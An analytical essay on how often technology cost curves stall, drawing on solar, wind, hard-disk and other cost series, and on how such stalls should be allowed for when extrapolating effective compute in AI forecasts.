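# Stalls in technology cost curves and how to allow for them in AI forecasts

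## What cost curves are, and what AI forecasts take from them

A technology cost curve shows how the cost of a fixed unit of a technology, such as a watt of solar capacity, a tonne of aluminium or a single transistor, changes over time or as makers produce more of it. For many technologies, the cost has fallen by roughly the same percentage every year for decades, so engineers, governments and investors forecast it by fitting a line to past data and extending it. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, call this trend extrapolation and note that its success depends on picking a suitable curve. People forecast artificial intelligence in much the same way, because the computation used to train AI systems has become cheaper very fast and the systems have become more capable as developers used more of it. These forecasts can go wrong because some cost curves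 go flat, for a few years or permanently.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out four scenarios for 2030, which the OECD developed with a historical analogue for each. The analogue for "progress continues" is the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years over five decades. For "progress stalls" it is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. The OECD considers all four scenarios plausible. Estimating how likely each one is requires counting outcomes across many technologies, because a single analogue doesn't show the odds.

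### Unit cost, and why forecasters draw it on a logarithmic scale

Unit cost is the inflation-adjusted cost or price of one fixed unit of a technology. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) report that a watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, a fall by a factor of about 310 before adjusting for inflation. But $256 in 1956 was worth about $1,910 in 2013 money, so the real fall was by a factor of about 2,330. Keeping the unit fixed is harder than adjusting for inflation. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) point out that a transistor inside a modern chip performs quite differently from the separate component called a transistor decades ago. They still use unit cost because it lets them compare dozens of unrelated products.

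An exponential decline is a fall by the same percentage every year. Take something that costs $100 and gets 10% cheaper annually, which is about the rate Farmer and Lafond give for solar modules since 1980. It costs $90 after one year, $81 after two and about $73 after three. The saving shrinks in dollars each year, so on an ordinary chart the curve plunges and then appears to flatten, although the rate of improvement has not changed at all. On a logarithmic scale equal distances stand for equal ratios, and the step from $100 to $90 is exactly as tall as the step from $10 to $9. In symbols, if cost at time *t* is

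p(t) = p(0) · e^(μt),

then

log p(t) = log p(0) + μt,

which is the equation of a straight line with slope μ. The slope is negative when the technology is getting cheaper.

On a chart with a logarithmic cost axis, a steady percentage decline is a straight line sloping down. A stall is a period of at least three years in which a unit cost that had been falling stops falling, so the line runs level or turns up. A slowdown is a lasting shift to a shallower downward slope. A chart with a linear cost axis is unreliable for identifying either one, because every exponential decline eventually looks like a stall on it.

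Some technologies show no long-term fall in cost. Farmer and Lafond compare solar modules with coal and nuclear power. The real price of coal has fluctuated within a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend, while the cost of American nuclear electricity generally rose, by a factor of two or three. Even solar costs had been rising for some years when Nagy and colleagues fitted the data up to 2009, partly because materials had become more expensive, though people in the industry expected the rise to be short-lived.

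### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore of the chipmaker Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers have since generalised Moore's law to other technologies, as the hypothesis that unit cost falls by a constant percentage each year.

Wright's law, also called the experience curve, is the hypothesis that unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles. That percentage is called the learning rate. The law comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aeroplane manufacture. With a learning rate of 20%, a product that costs $100 today will cost $80 once cumulative production has doubled, and $64 once it has doubled again. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, write the law as another straight line,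 this time between the logarithm of cost and the logarithm of cumulative production.

Under Moore's law, as Nagy and colleagues put it, progress depends on time and not on anything people control, such as research spending. Under Wright's law, cumulative production is a proxy for accumulated effort, and "the more we make the more we learn". Lafond and colleagues are rightly more cautious about the cause, since a cheaper product also sells more, and some of the correlation may exist because lower costs raise production.

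In practice it can be hard to tell the two laws apart. The economist Devendra Sahal noticed in 1979 that if cumulative production grows exponentially, one law implies the other. Suppose the learning rate is 20% and cumulative production doubles every two years. Cost then falls by about 10.6% a year, which fits both laws equally well. Their forecasts differ only when the growth of production changes. If doubling starts to take four years, Wright's law gives a fall of about 5.4% a year, while Moore's law still gives 10.6%. A cost trend may therefore break when plotted against time but continue when plotted against production, which is one reason the choice of predictor matters when counting stalls.

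### From dollars to effective compute

AI forecasters mainly extrapolate three quantities. The first is training spending, which is what a developer spends on computation for a single model. The second is price-performance, which Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) defines as the calculations per second that each inflation-adjusted dollar buys in GPUs, the chips used for most AI training. Price-performance is the inverse of unit cost, so if it grows by 49% a year, the cost of a given amount of computing power falls by about 33% a year. The third is algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance. The name is a little misleading, since better training data may account for much of the gain, as the research group Epoch AI argues in *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

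The three form a chain, which *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes as a pair of conversions: price-performance turns dollars into operations, and algorithmic efficiency turns operations into performance. Some round numbers from *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the economic effects of AI, make this concrete. One of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $30,000 and performs about 10^15 operations per second, or some 3 × 10^22 in a year, which comes to roughly 10^18 operations a year for each dollar. A developer who buys $100 million worth of them can therefore perform about 10^26 operations in a year, at peak speed and before paying for power, cooling and networking. Now suppose someone finds a training method that reaches the same performance with half the operations. The same chips do the work that 2 × 10^26 operations would have done under the old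 method. That larger number is the effective compute:

effective compute = spending × price-performance × algorithmic efficiency.

In GATE, one unit of effective compute costs 1/(H × S), where H is hardware efficiency and S is software efficiency. This is the closest AI equivalent to a solar panel's cost per watt. It does not include spending. Companies and their investors decide how much to spend, and spending can stop growing for reasons unrelated to technology.

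When quantities multiply, their growth factors multiply too, and the logarithms of those factors add. The growth rates below for spending and price-performance come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The rate for algorithms comes from Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which combines about 40 benchmarks into one scale of capability. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year |
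|---|---|---|
| Spending on a training run | 3.5× | 0.54 |
| Price-performance of chips | 1.49× | 0.17 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 6× | 0.78 |
| Effective compute (the product) | about 31× | 1.5 |

The first two rows multiply to 5.2, which roughly matches Epoch AI's separate estimate that training compute grows 5× a year. The match is only limited evidence that the figures are consistent, because the chip figure starts in 2023 and the compute figure in 2020. Price-performance, the purest cost curve of the three, accounts for only about 12% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

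This multiplication dates back to at least 2020, when *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* multiplied a 300,000-fold increase in the compute of the largest AI experiments between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain in efficiency to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report of the same year used the method to forecast when AI would match human abilities, by estimating when effective compute would reach the amount needed to train something like a human brain. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Cotra's median was 2050, and later models, including GATE, kept the method and added the effect of AI on AI research.

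The product can mislead because it treats an algorithmic improvement as worth the same factor at every scale, and some improvements are worth more at larger scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the Transformer, the design underlying current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Part of what forecasters record as algorithmic progress may therefore come from larger training runs, and would fade if the runs stopped growing. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) for the AI Futures model calls the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "increasingly fraught", though its forecasts still build on it.

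### What two flat years do to a five-year forecast

If chip price-performance grows by a factor of 1.49 a year for five years, a dollar buys 1.49^5, or about 7.3, times as much computing power as at the start. If two of those years are flat, it buys only 1.49^3, or about 3.3, times as much. A forecast that ignored this possibility would be too high by a factor of 2.2, whichever two years were flat. Two flat years would not count as a stall under the three-year definition. With three flat years, the dollar buys only 2.2 times as much as at the start.

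If spending and algorithms carry on as before, a forecast of effective compute is off by the same factor of 2.2, a modest error in a quantity that grows 31-fold in a year. But the faster a quantity normally grows, the larger the error from a year without growth. Algorithmic progress normally multiplies effective compute by six each year, so two years without it would put the forecast off by a factor of 36. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a possible 125-fold growth in training compute by 2030 in one place and roughly 3,000-fold in another. Those figures match three and five years of fivefold annual growth, so the gap between them comes from a two-year difference in the counting.

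The rate of 1.49 already includes a nearly flat spell. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* reports that price-performance grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as a new generation of chips took over. Subtracting flat years from 1.49 to allow for pauses between chip generations may therefore count the same pause twice, since a three-year average can already include such pauses. Subtracting years for a stall of five or ten years does not have this problem, because a three-year record is too short to contain one.

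A flat input also delays whatever depends on it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled the length of software task, in human working time, that AI agents can complete. They assumed that algorithmic progress itself depends on compute for experiments, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length. Using OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028, they found that agents would handle month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests. Their starting trend is now out of date. They used a doubling time of seven months for task length, but the evaluator METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at about 3.6 months. The size of the delay also depends heavily on the assumption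 that research is limited by compute and not by labour. However, they assumed that price-performance would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate throughout, so a stall in chips would add to the delay.

Anyone who wants to allow for stalls therefore needs to know how often cost trends stall, whether time or cumulative production predicts cost better out of sample (on data not used to fit the curve), and how to use the answers in an AI forecast. The main tool for the second question is the hindcast, in which the forecaster picks a past date, makes a forecast using only the data available then, and compares it with what happened. Repeating this for many dates and technologies shows how large a method's errors usually are.

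AI's own records are too short to provide most of the evidence, which has to come from other products such as beer and aluminium. Epoch AI's chip series covers twelve quarters, whereas the 62 series that Nagy and colleagues assembled run from 10 to 39 years. These products seem a reasonable guide to chips because, in Nagy and colleagues' data, information technologies improve faster than most but their curves have a similar shape. That finding counts against a remark by Bill Gates, which they address, that exponential improvement is rare and that information technology has spoiled everyone.

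## Deciding what counts as a stall and counting how often they happen

Under the three-year definition, a stall begins in a year when unit cost reaches a new low and none of the next three yearly figures goes below it. The stall lasts until unit cost falls below that low.

The definition also requires that the cost had been falling, which excludes many cases. Coal's trendless price, for example, might otherwise count as the longest stall on record, but it doesn't qualify because there was no earlier decline to interrupt. Coal's history is of little use in forecasting a technology that has been getting cheaper for decades, as computer chips have.

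### Three tests

The rule above uses the simplest test, which looks for k years without improvement, and sets k to three. The test is easy to apply to any series, but yearly costs are noisy, so a series will sometimes go k years without a new low even though the underlying trend has not changed.

How often stalls happen depends on how large the average yearly fall in cost is compared with the volatility, K, which is the standard deviation of yearly changes in the logarithm of cost. Farmer and Lafond give both figures for each of their 66 cost series. If each year's change is an independent random draw around a fixed average, a simplified form of their model, then a standard result about random walks gives the chance that a new low stands for the next k years. The chances for four of their technologies are as follows.

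| Series | Average yearly fall | Volatility K | New low stands 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | 2% | under 0.01% | close to 0 |
| Cyclohexane (an industrial chemical) | 5% | 0.05 | 16% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Solar modules | 10% | 0.15 | 25% | 7% | 2.5% |
| Primary aluminium | 2% | 0.08 | 40% | 19% | 13% |

Every flat spell in this table is a false alarm, because the calculation holds the trend fixed. Cyclohexane's average fall and volatility are about equal, which is typical of the improving series. Three flat years would be strong evidence that something had changed in transistors, but close to meaningless in aluminium. The real false-alarm rates are probably somewhat higher, since Farmer and Lafond found that bad years tend to follow bad years, which lengthens flat spells.

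Statisticians more often look for a break in the trend by fitting a line with one or more kinks and checking whether the kinks improve the fit by more than chance would. Bolinger, Wiser and O'Shaughnessy (2022) did this for American wind and solar farms in *Levelized cost-based learning analysis of utility-scale wind and solar*. They used the levelized cost of energy, which is the lifetime cost of building and running a plant divided by the electricity it produces. For wind between 1982 and 2020, they found kinks at about 2006 and 2010. Between the two, the learning rate was −10%, so cost rose by 10% with each doubling of the world's wind capacity. Capacity grew from 66.8 to 210.6 gigawatts in that time, or 1.66 doublings, so the fitted cost rose by about 17% in four years, which is a stall under the three-year rule.

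The solar data run from 2007 to 2020 and contain a single break, around 2014, after which costs fell faster. A break can therefore be an acceleration, and it counts as a stall only if costs are flat or rising afterwards.

The result of a break test can also depend on an arbitrary cut-off. Epoch AI ran one on its combined scale of AI capability and found a kink in April 2024, with a slope of 0.352 a year before it and 0.689 after. The new slope was 1.95 times as steep, but Epoch AI had set its threshold for an acceleration at a factor of two, so the change did not count as one. Many of Farmer and Lafond's series are also short, with only 15 or 20 yearly points, and a kink in 15 noisy points is hard to tell from random variation.

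The hardest thing to establish is that a cost has a permanent floor. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, argue that onshore wind has one by splitting its cost into parts. Turbines have become about 4% cheaper a year since 1980. The rest of the investment, which covers items such as installation and permits, has fluctuated for almost three decades without declining. If both patterns continue, wind power will still cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and will approach a floor of about $35. Solar has no such floor in their data, because both the modules and the rest of the system have become about 12% cheaper a year. They expect solar to cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050.

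The other two tests would miss a floor of this kind. Suppose a wind farm costs $100, half for the turbines and half for everything else. In the first year the total falls by 2%. After 25 years the turbines cost $18 and the total is $68, falling by about 1% a year. The total has set a new low every year, and the line has bent too gradually to show an obvious kink. In the terms used here this is a slowdown, since the rate of improvement stays above zero. The flat non-turbine costs aren't a stall either, because there is no record of them ever falling. They still matter a great deal to a forecast, and the way to find them is to look at the parts separately.

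A plateau that looks permanent may also end without warning. *In Search of the Production Steady State* (McCarthy, 2021) examines the labour hours needed for each vehicle on a commercial production line. It puts the start of a plateau at the point where the next unit is as likely to take more hours as fewer. From unit 201 to unit 538, the hours hovered around an average of 364, with a variation of about 4%. The Dickey-Fuller test, which distinguishes a series that keeps returning to a fixed level from one that wanders, strongly supported a plateau. But at unit 539, after 338 units of evidence for a steady state, the hours rose sharply.

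The three-year rule is the most practical test for counting stalls, provided the count is reported with the false-alarm rate for that series. Break tests suit long records and questions about slowdowns. Identifying a floor requires breaking the cost into parts and having a good reason to think that one of them will never improve.

### How units, prices and inflation change the verdict

All of these tests take the cost series as given, but the same technology can stall in one series and not in another.

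Apparent stalls most often come from the unit used to measure cost. Suppose wind developers move to a larger turbine that costs 10% more per megawatt and produces 25% more electricity per megawatt. Measured by capacity, wind has become more expensive. Measured by electricity, and setting aside running costs, it has become 12% cheaper. Bolinger and colleagues chose levelized cost for this reason, and argue that studies of up-front cost alone understate how much the industry has learned. Farmer and Lafond's data include television sets, which improved enormously while the series kept counting each set as one television. Stricter standards can also make a technology's progress look smaller than it is. Farmer and Lafond point out that making electricity cleaner and safer has raised the price of coal and nuclear power, so part of the rise in nuclear costs paid for cleaner, safer electricity.

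Price and cost can also change at different rates. If a manufacturer's cost per unit falls from $80 to $58 over three years while the market price stays at $100, the price series shows a stall and the cost series shows a 10% annual decline. In solar power, prices fell faster than costs. *Cost Dynamics of Clean Energy Technologies* puts the learning rate for module prices between 2011 and 2019 at 39%, almost double the traditional 20%. It also cites work by Reichelstein and Sahoo, who concluded that cheaper manufacturing explains only part of the steep price fall between 2008 and 2013. Chinese producers had expanded so quickly that prices no longer covered their full costs. If margins recover after such a period, prices can flatten while factories keep improving. Wind's stall from 2006 to 2010 is similarly ambiguous, because turbine makers were raising prices to rebuild their profits, and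 Bolinger and colleagues could not remove that effect from their data. AI forecasts have the same problem, because chip price-performance depends on what the seller charges.

Adjusting for inflation mostly affects whether slowly improving technologies count as stalled. Aluminium has become about 2% cheaper a year in real terms. With inflation at 3%, its nominal price would rise by almost 1% a year, which would look like a stall lasting decades. The adjustment hardly matters for transistors, which became 39% cheaper a year. High inflation can also make a product appear to improve when it hasn't, because a product whose nominal price stays the same through a year of 8% inflation gets 7% cheaper in real terms.

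Besides adjusting for inflation, Bolinger and colleagues removed the effects of steel and silicon prices, exchange rates, interest rates, tariffs, taxes, and regional differences in wind, sunshine and wages. This lowered their full-period learning rate for wind from 18% to 15% and for solar from 27% to 24%, because part of the raw decline came from falling interest rates and other outside factors. Wind's stall still appeared after these adjustments, so it is better evidence than a stall in raw prices, which might have come entirely from expensive steel.

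### The 13 series that Farmer and Lafond dropped

A count of stalls can start with the largest collection of cost series. Farmer and Lafond began with 66, mostly from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, which its creators filled with whatever data they could find in the literature. Because they wanted to test forecasts for technologies that are improving, they ran a one-sided t-test on the yearly changes in each series and dropped those where they could not reject the hypothesis of no improvement at the 10% level. That removed 13 series, or 20%.

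Failures were spread very unevenly across sectors. Six of the ten energy series failed: nuclear electricity, crude oil, motor gasoline, gas pipelines, gas-turbine power and Brazilian ethanol. So did two of the four food series (corn and cane sugar) and one household appliance (the gas range). Only four of 43 chemicals failed, and all four computing and electronics series passed. A forecaster who uses all technologies as the reference class for AI chips will get a more pessimistic answer than one who uses only hardware, but four series are too few to say much about hardware.

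It would be a mistake to read the 13 as stalls. The test compares the average yearly fall with the noise in that average:

t = average yearly fall ÷ (K ÷ √n),

where n is the number of yearly changes. A series can fail because it is not improving, or because it is noisy or short. Brazilian ethanol and geothermal electricity both became about 5% cheaper a year over roughly 25 years. Geothermal, with a volatility of 0.02, passed easily. Ethanol, with a volatility of 0.22, failed.

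Gas-turbine power shows the effect of a short record. Its cost fell by about 4% a year with a volatility of 0.15, but the series has only ten yearly figures, which give nine changes. The resulting t-statistic is 0.8, below the roughly 1.4 needed to pass. A technology that truly improved at this rate, with this much noise, would fail the test about seven times in ten on a record this short. It would need about 25 years of data for an even chance of passing.

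Other excluded series showed no improvement over the period covered. The cost of nuclear electricity rose by about 14% a year on average, and the cost of crude oil was roughly flat. These had no fall in cost to interrupt, so they are not stalls either. However, some of the 53 series that passed contain flat or rising spells. The cost of solar modules, for example, had been rising for some years before 2009, but the series still passed comfortably.

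The exclusion does affect the claim that trends persist, because the test uses each technology's full record, including the years that the hindcasts predict. For example, a technology might get 5% cheaper a year for ten years and then 3% more expensive a year for another ten, with a volatility of 0.04 around each trend. At the halfway point, a forecaster would have seen a clear downward trend (t is about 4) and made a very bad forecast. Over the full 20 years, the average fall is only 1% a year and t drops to about 0.8, so the technology is excluded and the bad forecast is never counted. If data collection had stopped after ten years, the same technology would have stayed in the sample as a success.

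Later researchers tend to leave out this qualification. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites Farmer and Lafond for the claim that a technology's improvement rate is constant over time, at least to a good approximation. But Farmer and Lafond say that several of their series have clear breaks in trend, though not large or common enough to prevent forecasting. They also say that progress at longer horizons tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although they could detect no such bias up to 11 years ahead. They report that their results barely change when they remove data, but removing more series is a poor test of what adding the 13 back would do.

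The 53 series are good evidence that extrapolation works for technologies that turn out to improve over their whole record. Chips have improved up to now, but a forecaster in 2026 does not know whether they belong in that group.

### Steps and waits

*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) is the study that comes closest to counting flat spells directly. Its Step And Wait model assumes that a technology stands still most of the time and improves in jumps, and it forecasts the size of each jump and the time until the next one.

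They collected data on technologies in six markets: lighting, computer storage, display monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. For each market they chose the attribute on which products mainly compete, such as lumens per watt for lamps or bytes per square inch for storage. They recorded the best performance of any product on sale each year. This gave them 25 usable technologies, with data for 804 of a possible 901 technology-years. A "step" is any improvement in the record, however small, and a "wait" is the time between steps.

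The model has two halves with the same structure. Leaving out some detail, they are:

expected step = M × (the technology's own step factor) × exp(covariates)

expected wait = W × (the technology's own wait factor) × exp(covariates)

M and W are constants shared by all technologies. Each technology also has its own factors, which allow for differences such as incandescent lamps going longer between steps than hard disks. The model estimates these factors partly from the technology's own history and partly from the other technologies. The forecast for a technology with no history is the average of the pool, and it moves towards the technology's own average as steps accumulate. The covariates are the year of introduction, the order of entry into the market, the number of competing technologies, the number of earlier steps, the average earlier wait, and the latest step or wait. Newer technologies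 had larger steps and shorter waits, while those with more competitors had smaller steps and longer waits.

To test the model, Sood and colleagues held back the last five years of each record, 2005 to 2009, and forecast them from the earlier data. To make the comparison fair, they started every rival model from the last known point and pooled information across technologies in those models too. These are the median errors on a logarithmic scale, for the versions without covariates.

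| Model | Median error | Roughly, forecast off by |
|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 22% |
| No change at all | 0.24 | 27% |
| Logistic (S-curve) | 0.27 | 31% |
| Exponential (Moore's law) | 0.45 | 57% |

Adding the covariates lowered the error to 0.13 for Step And Wait and 0.30 for the exponential. A forecast of no change for five years beat the usual exponential by a wide margin, and Step And Wait beat that flat forecast by a much smaller one.

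The records did stand still for much of the test. In 2005 and 2006 the model's median error was zero, so the best product had not changed for at least half the technologies. For five of the 25, including optical disks and copper and aluminium cable, the error over the whole five years rounds to zero, which is hard to explain unless nothing improved.

The predicted waits are also long. The average wait is more than three years for 20 of the 25 technologies, and the median is 4.5 years. The averages range from 1.25 years for magnetic disks to almost 20 for incandescent lamps. Taken at face value, this suggests that most technologies spend much of their time in what looks like a stall.

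The record compiled by Sood and colleagues should not be taken at face value as evidence about cost. It tracks the performance of the best product on the market, so the line is flat between product releases by construction, and they say they assume no small improvements between steps. It also leaves out the price buyers paid. If a printer kept the same resolution for five years while its price halved, the record would show five flat years.

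The 2013 blog post *Moore, Kryder vs. SAW* compares how density and price change for hard disks. At one shop, the newest drives held four terabytes and cost 6.7 cents per gigabyte, while the previous generation held three terabytes and cost 4.3 cents. A new generation typically starts out more expensive per gigabyte than the last and gets cheaper over its life. Bytes per square inch climb in steps, but the price of storage can keep falling between them. The post concludes that a continuous model would still suit forecasts of storage cost.

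The researchers' handling of missing years also biases the data towards flat stretches. They filled a gap with the old value if a later record confirmed that nothing had changed, but left it as missing if a later record showed a change. The missing years, about a tenth of the total, therefore come from stretches in which the technology improved. Some of the predicted waits are also based on very little history. Semiconductor storage enters the data in 2002, so its predicted wait of five years depends heavily on the other technologies.

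A long wait between steps doesn't rule out a steady long-run trend. For magnetic disks, dividing the average step by the average wait gives growth of 0.28 a year on the logarithmic scale, close to the 0.31 from an exponential fit. The evidence on steps and waits is best read as an upper limit on how often costs stall. It also suggests that a five-year forecast from the last data point may end between two steps.

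### Breaks in energy and plateaus in factories

Most other counts measure something slightly different from a stall. *Non-Constant Learning Rates in Retrospective Experience Curve Analyses*, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, examined eight energy technologies, including fluorescent lighting, fuel cells and home solar systems, and found a bend in five of the eight experience curves. All five bends were towards faster learning, but counting every change of slope as a failure of the trend would give a failure rate of over 60%.

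Results from factory data are different. In *A New Learning Curve for Department of Defense Acquisition Programs*, Elshaw and his co-authors (2021) studied production data for 169 types of American military equipment. A curve whose learning rate shrinks as production grows fit the data better than the standard one, but they concluded that shrinking rates were "present but not pervasive". This is evidence about slowdowns for a particular product on a particular production line, where workers repeat the same tasks. The cost of a whole technology can keep falling after costs on one line level off, because a better product or a new factory replaces it.

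The wind and solar study is the most useful of these for counting stalls, since it covers a known number of years and measures cost carefully. It contains one stall, in wind. Choosing other series would easily turn up more. For example, the study's solar data begin in 2007 and so leave out most of the rise in module prices before 2009.

### From a count to a yearly hazard

A forecaster needs a probability per year, the stall hazard, which is the chance that a stall begins in a given year if none is under way:

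stall hazard = stalls begun ÷ technology-years at risk.

A year is at risk if the series is not already in a stall and the data continue long enough afterwards to reveal one. With a three-year rule, a stall that starts at any of the last three figures in a series cannot be detected. The wind series has yearly data from 1982 to 2020, so a detectable stall could have started in any year from 1982 to 2017. Leaving out the years inside the stall gives 33 years at risk. Solar adds 11, from 2007 to 2017. One stall in 44 years is a hazard of about 2.3% a year.

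The 2.3% annual hazard rests on a single event, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 12%. If the annual hazard is h, the chance of at least one stall beginning within n years is 1 − (1 − h)^n. Over five years, that chance is 11% at a hazard of 2.3%, but less than 1% at the low end of the interval and about 47% at the high end.

Dividing Farmer and Lafond's 13 exclusions by the 1,190 yearly changes in all 66 series gives about 1.1%, but this is not the yearly hazard of a stall. Nobody has shown that 13 stalls began in those years, and the calculation leaves out any stalls in the 53 series that were kept.

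Two biases make stalls look rarer than they are. The more familiar is survivorship bias, which arises because technologies that stalled badly are less likely to end up in a database of improving technologies. Suppose that 100 technologies each have 20 years of data, and that 30 of them stall for good, on average halfway through. The true hazard is 30 stalls in 1,700 years at risk, or 1.8% a year. If ten of the stalled series are missing, the estimate falls to 20 stalls in 1,600 years, or 1.25% a year, which is almost a third too low. The second bias arises when records omit a technology's early years. One contribution to the National Academies' *Modeling the Economics of Greenhouse Gas Mitigation* (2011) reports that the early costs of pollution controls for power plants departed substantially from the standard curve. A series that begins after such troubles will look smoother than the technology's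 actual cost history.

The other bias comes from series that end early. Most of the chemical series in Farmer and Lafond's data come from a Boston Consulting Group book published in 1972, so they stop just before the oil shock of 1973 raised the cost of making many of those chemicals. Bolinger and colleagues' data stop in 2020. *New study refocuses learning curve analysis on LCOE* (2022), a fact sheet on their work, mentions that supply problems and commodity prices put pressure on wind and solar costs in 2021 and 2022. Including the last three figures of each series makes this bias worse, because it adds years at risk in which no stall could be found. Those figures make up 16% of the data in the 66-series sample.

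Other errors inflate the count of stalls. Noise produces false stalls, at a rate of about 2% for a typical improving series and 7% for one like solar modules. Stalls in related technologies also tend to happen together, as they did when material prices rose in the 2000s, so ten stalls in ten energy technologies may amount to one event.

A single hazard also assumes that the risk is the same every year, and there is good evidence against that. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, analysed 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks in nine areas, including superconductors, AI benchmarks and Formula 1 racing. The waits between records varied enormously, and most attempts fell in a few long gaps. The longer a record had already stood, the longer it was likely to go on standing. In their model, a record that has survived 100 attempts has roughly an even chance of surviving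 another 100, provided 100 attempts is a small part of the whole history. Under a constant hazard, how long a record had already stood would not affect its chance of surviving.

This matters most once a technology is already flat, because the stall hazard can't be used to predict when the flat spell will end, and the average length of past stalls will underestimate how much longer a stall will last if it has already lasted a long time. It also means that a pooled hazard hides large differences between technologies. However, Yin and Wang measured waits in attempts rather than years, and a wait of many attempts may take little time in a field where the number of attempts grows quickly, as it has in AI.

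A reasonable working range for the chance that a stall begins in a technology with a long record of falling cost is 2% to 5% a year. The lower end matches both the wind and solar count and the noise in a typical series. The upper end is a judgement that allows for stalls missing from the data. The range implies a 10% to 23% chance that a stall begins within five years. The figure needs to be higher for a series as noisy as solar modules and could be lower for one as smooth as transistors. The table lists the sources of the evidence and how much of it can be turned into a rate.

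| Source | What counts as flat or broken | Sample | Result | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer and Lafond, exclusions | No significant improvement over the whole record | 66 cost series | 13 dropped (20%) | None, as these are not stalls |
| Farmer and Lafond, noise alone | A new low stands for three years although the trend is unchanged | Typical series; solar modules | Calculated from average fall and volatility | About 2% per new low; 7% for solar |
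| Bolinger and colleagues | Cost rises between two breaks in the trend | US wind and solar, 44 years at risk | 1 stall | 2.3% a year (0.1% to 12%) |
| Sood and colleagues, waits | The best product on sale does not improve | 25 technologies, 804 technology-years | Median predicted wait of 4.5 years | About half of new records stand three years; 9% for magnetic disks (if waits are exponentially distributed) |
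| Sood and colleagues, holdout | The best product does not improve for five years | 25 technologies, 2005–2009 | 5 flat throughout | 20% per five-year window |
| Baumgärtner and Farmer | One part of the cost has no long-term decline | Wind and solar, two parts each | 1 of 4 parts | None, as this is a slowdown towards a floor |
| *Non-Constant Learning Rates in Retrospective Experience Curve Analyses* | The learning rate changes | 8 energy technologies | 5 bends, all towards faster learning | None |
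| Elshaw | The learning rate shrinks as production grows | 169 types of military equipment | Some, but not most | None |
| Yin and Wang | No new record, counted in attempts | 6,700 tasks in nine areas | Long waits predict longer ones | Not constant, and not in years |

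## Why cost trends stalled, and which ones resumed

The stall hazard is the chance that a flat spell starts. The cause of the spell mostly determines how long it lasts and where the cost goes afterwards. Most well-known stalls were caused by a scarce input, sellers' ability to keep prices above cost, a physical limit, added requirements, or production that stopped growing. The table covers six trends. The solar figures are adjusted for inflation, and the sequencing and hard-disk figures are not.

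| Trend | Rate before | Flat or slow spell | Main cause | Position in 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules, price per watt | −8% a year, 1980–2004 | Flat, 2004–2009 | Silicon shortage | Far below the old trend line |
| DNA sequencing, price per genome | −45% a year, 2010–2015 | −15% a year, 2015–2025 | One dominant seller | New sellers, lower prices |
| Hard disks, price per gigabyte | About −32% a year up to 2009 | About −9% a year, 2013–2025 | Limits of the recording method | Still slow |
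| Processor clock speed | +39% a year, 1990–2004 | About +3% a year, 2004–2024 | Heat | Still slow, but parallel chips took over |
| Nuclear electricity, United States | Cost rising | Never fell for long | Added requirements, few orders | Latest reactors far over budget |
| Coal, price of the fuel | No trend since the 19th century | Not applicable | Better mining offset by poorer deposits | No trend |

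These are famous cases, not a random sample, so they can't show how common each cause is. Under the three-year definition, only solar modules had a clear cost stall. Cost declines slowed for sequencing and hard disks, and nuclear power and coal had no long decline to interrupt. Clock speed measures performance, not cost, but it belongs here because forecasters once extrapolated it in the same way.

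### A scarce input

In Gapminder's *Solar panel price trend* (2023), a yearly series in 2021 dollars, the price of a solar module fell from $31.88 a watt in 1980 to $4.11 in 2004. It then rose to $4.56 in 2007 and was still $4.15 in 2008, before dropping to $2.78 in 2009. This counts as a five-year stall because the price didn't fall below its 2004 level until 2009. An earlier flat spell, from 1988 to 1990, doesn't count because the price reached a new low in 1991.

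The start date is a little uncertain. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025), the source of the series, joins data from three sources, and one of the joins falls between 2003 and 2004. Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon Price Trend* (2025) shows the average wholesale price, not adjusted for inflation, rising from $3.10 in 2003 to $3.35 in 2004, which would put the start a year earlier.

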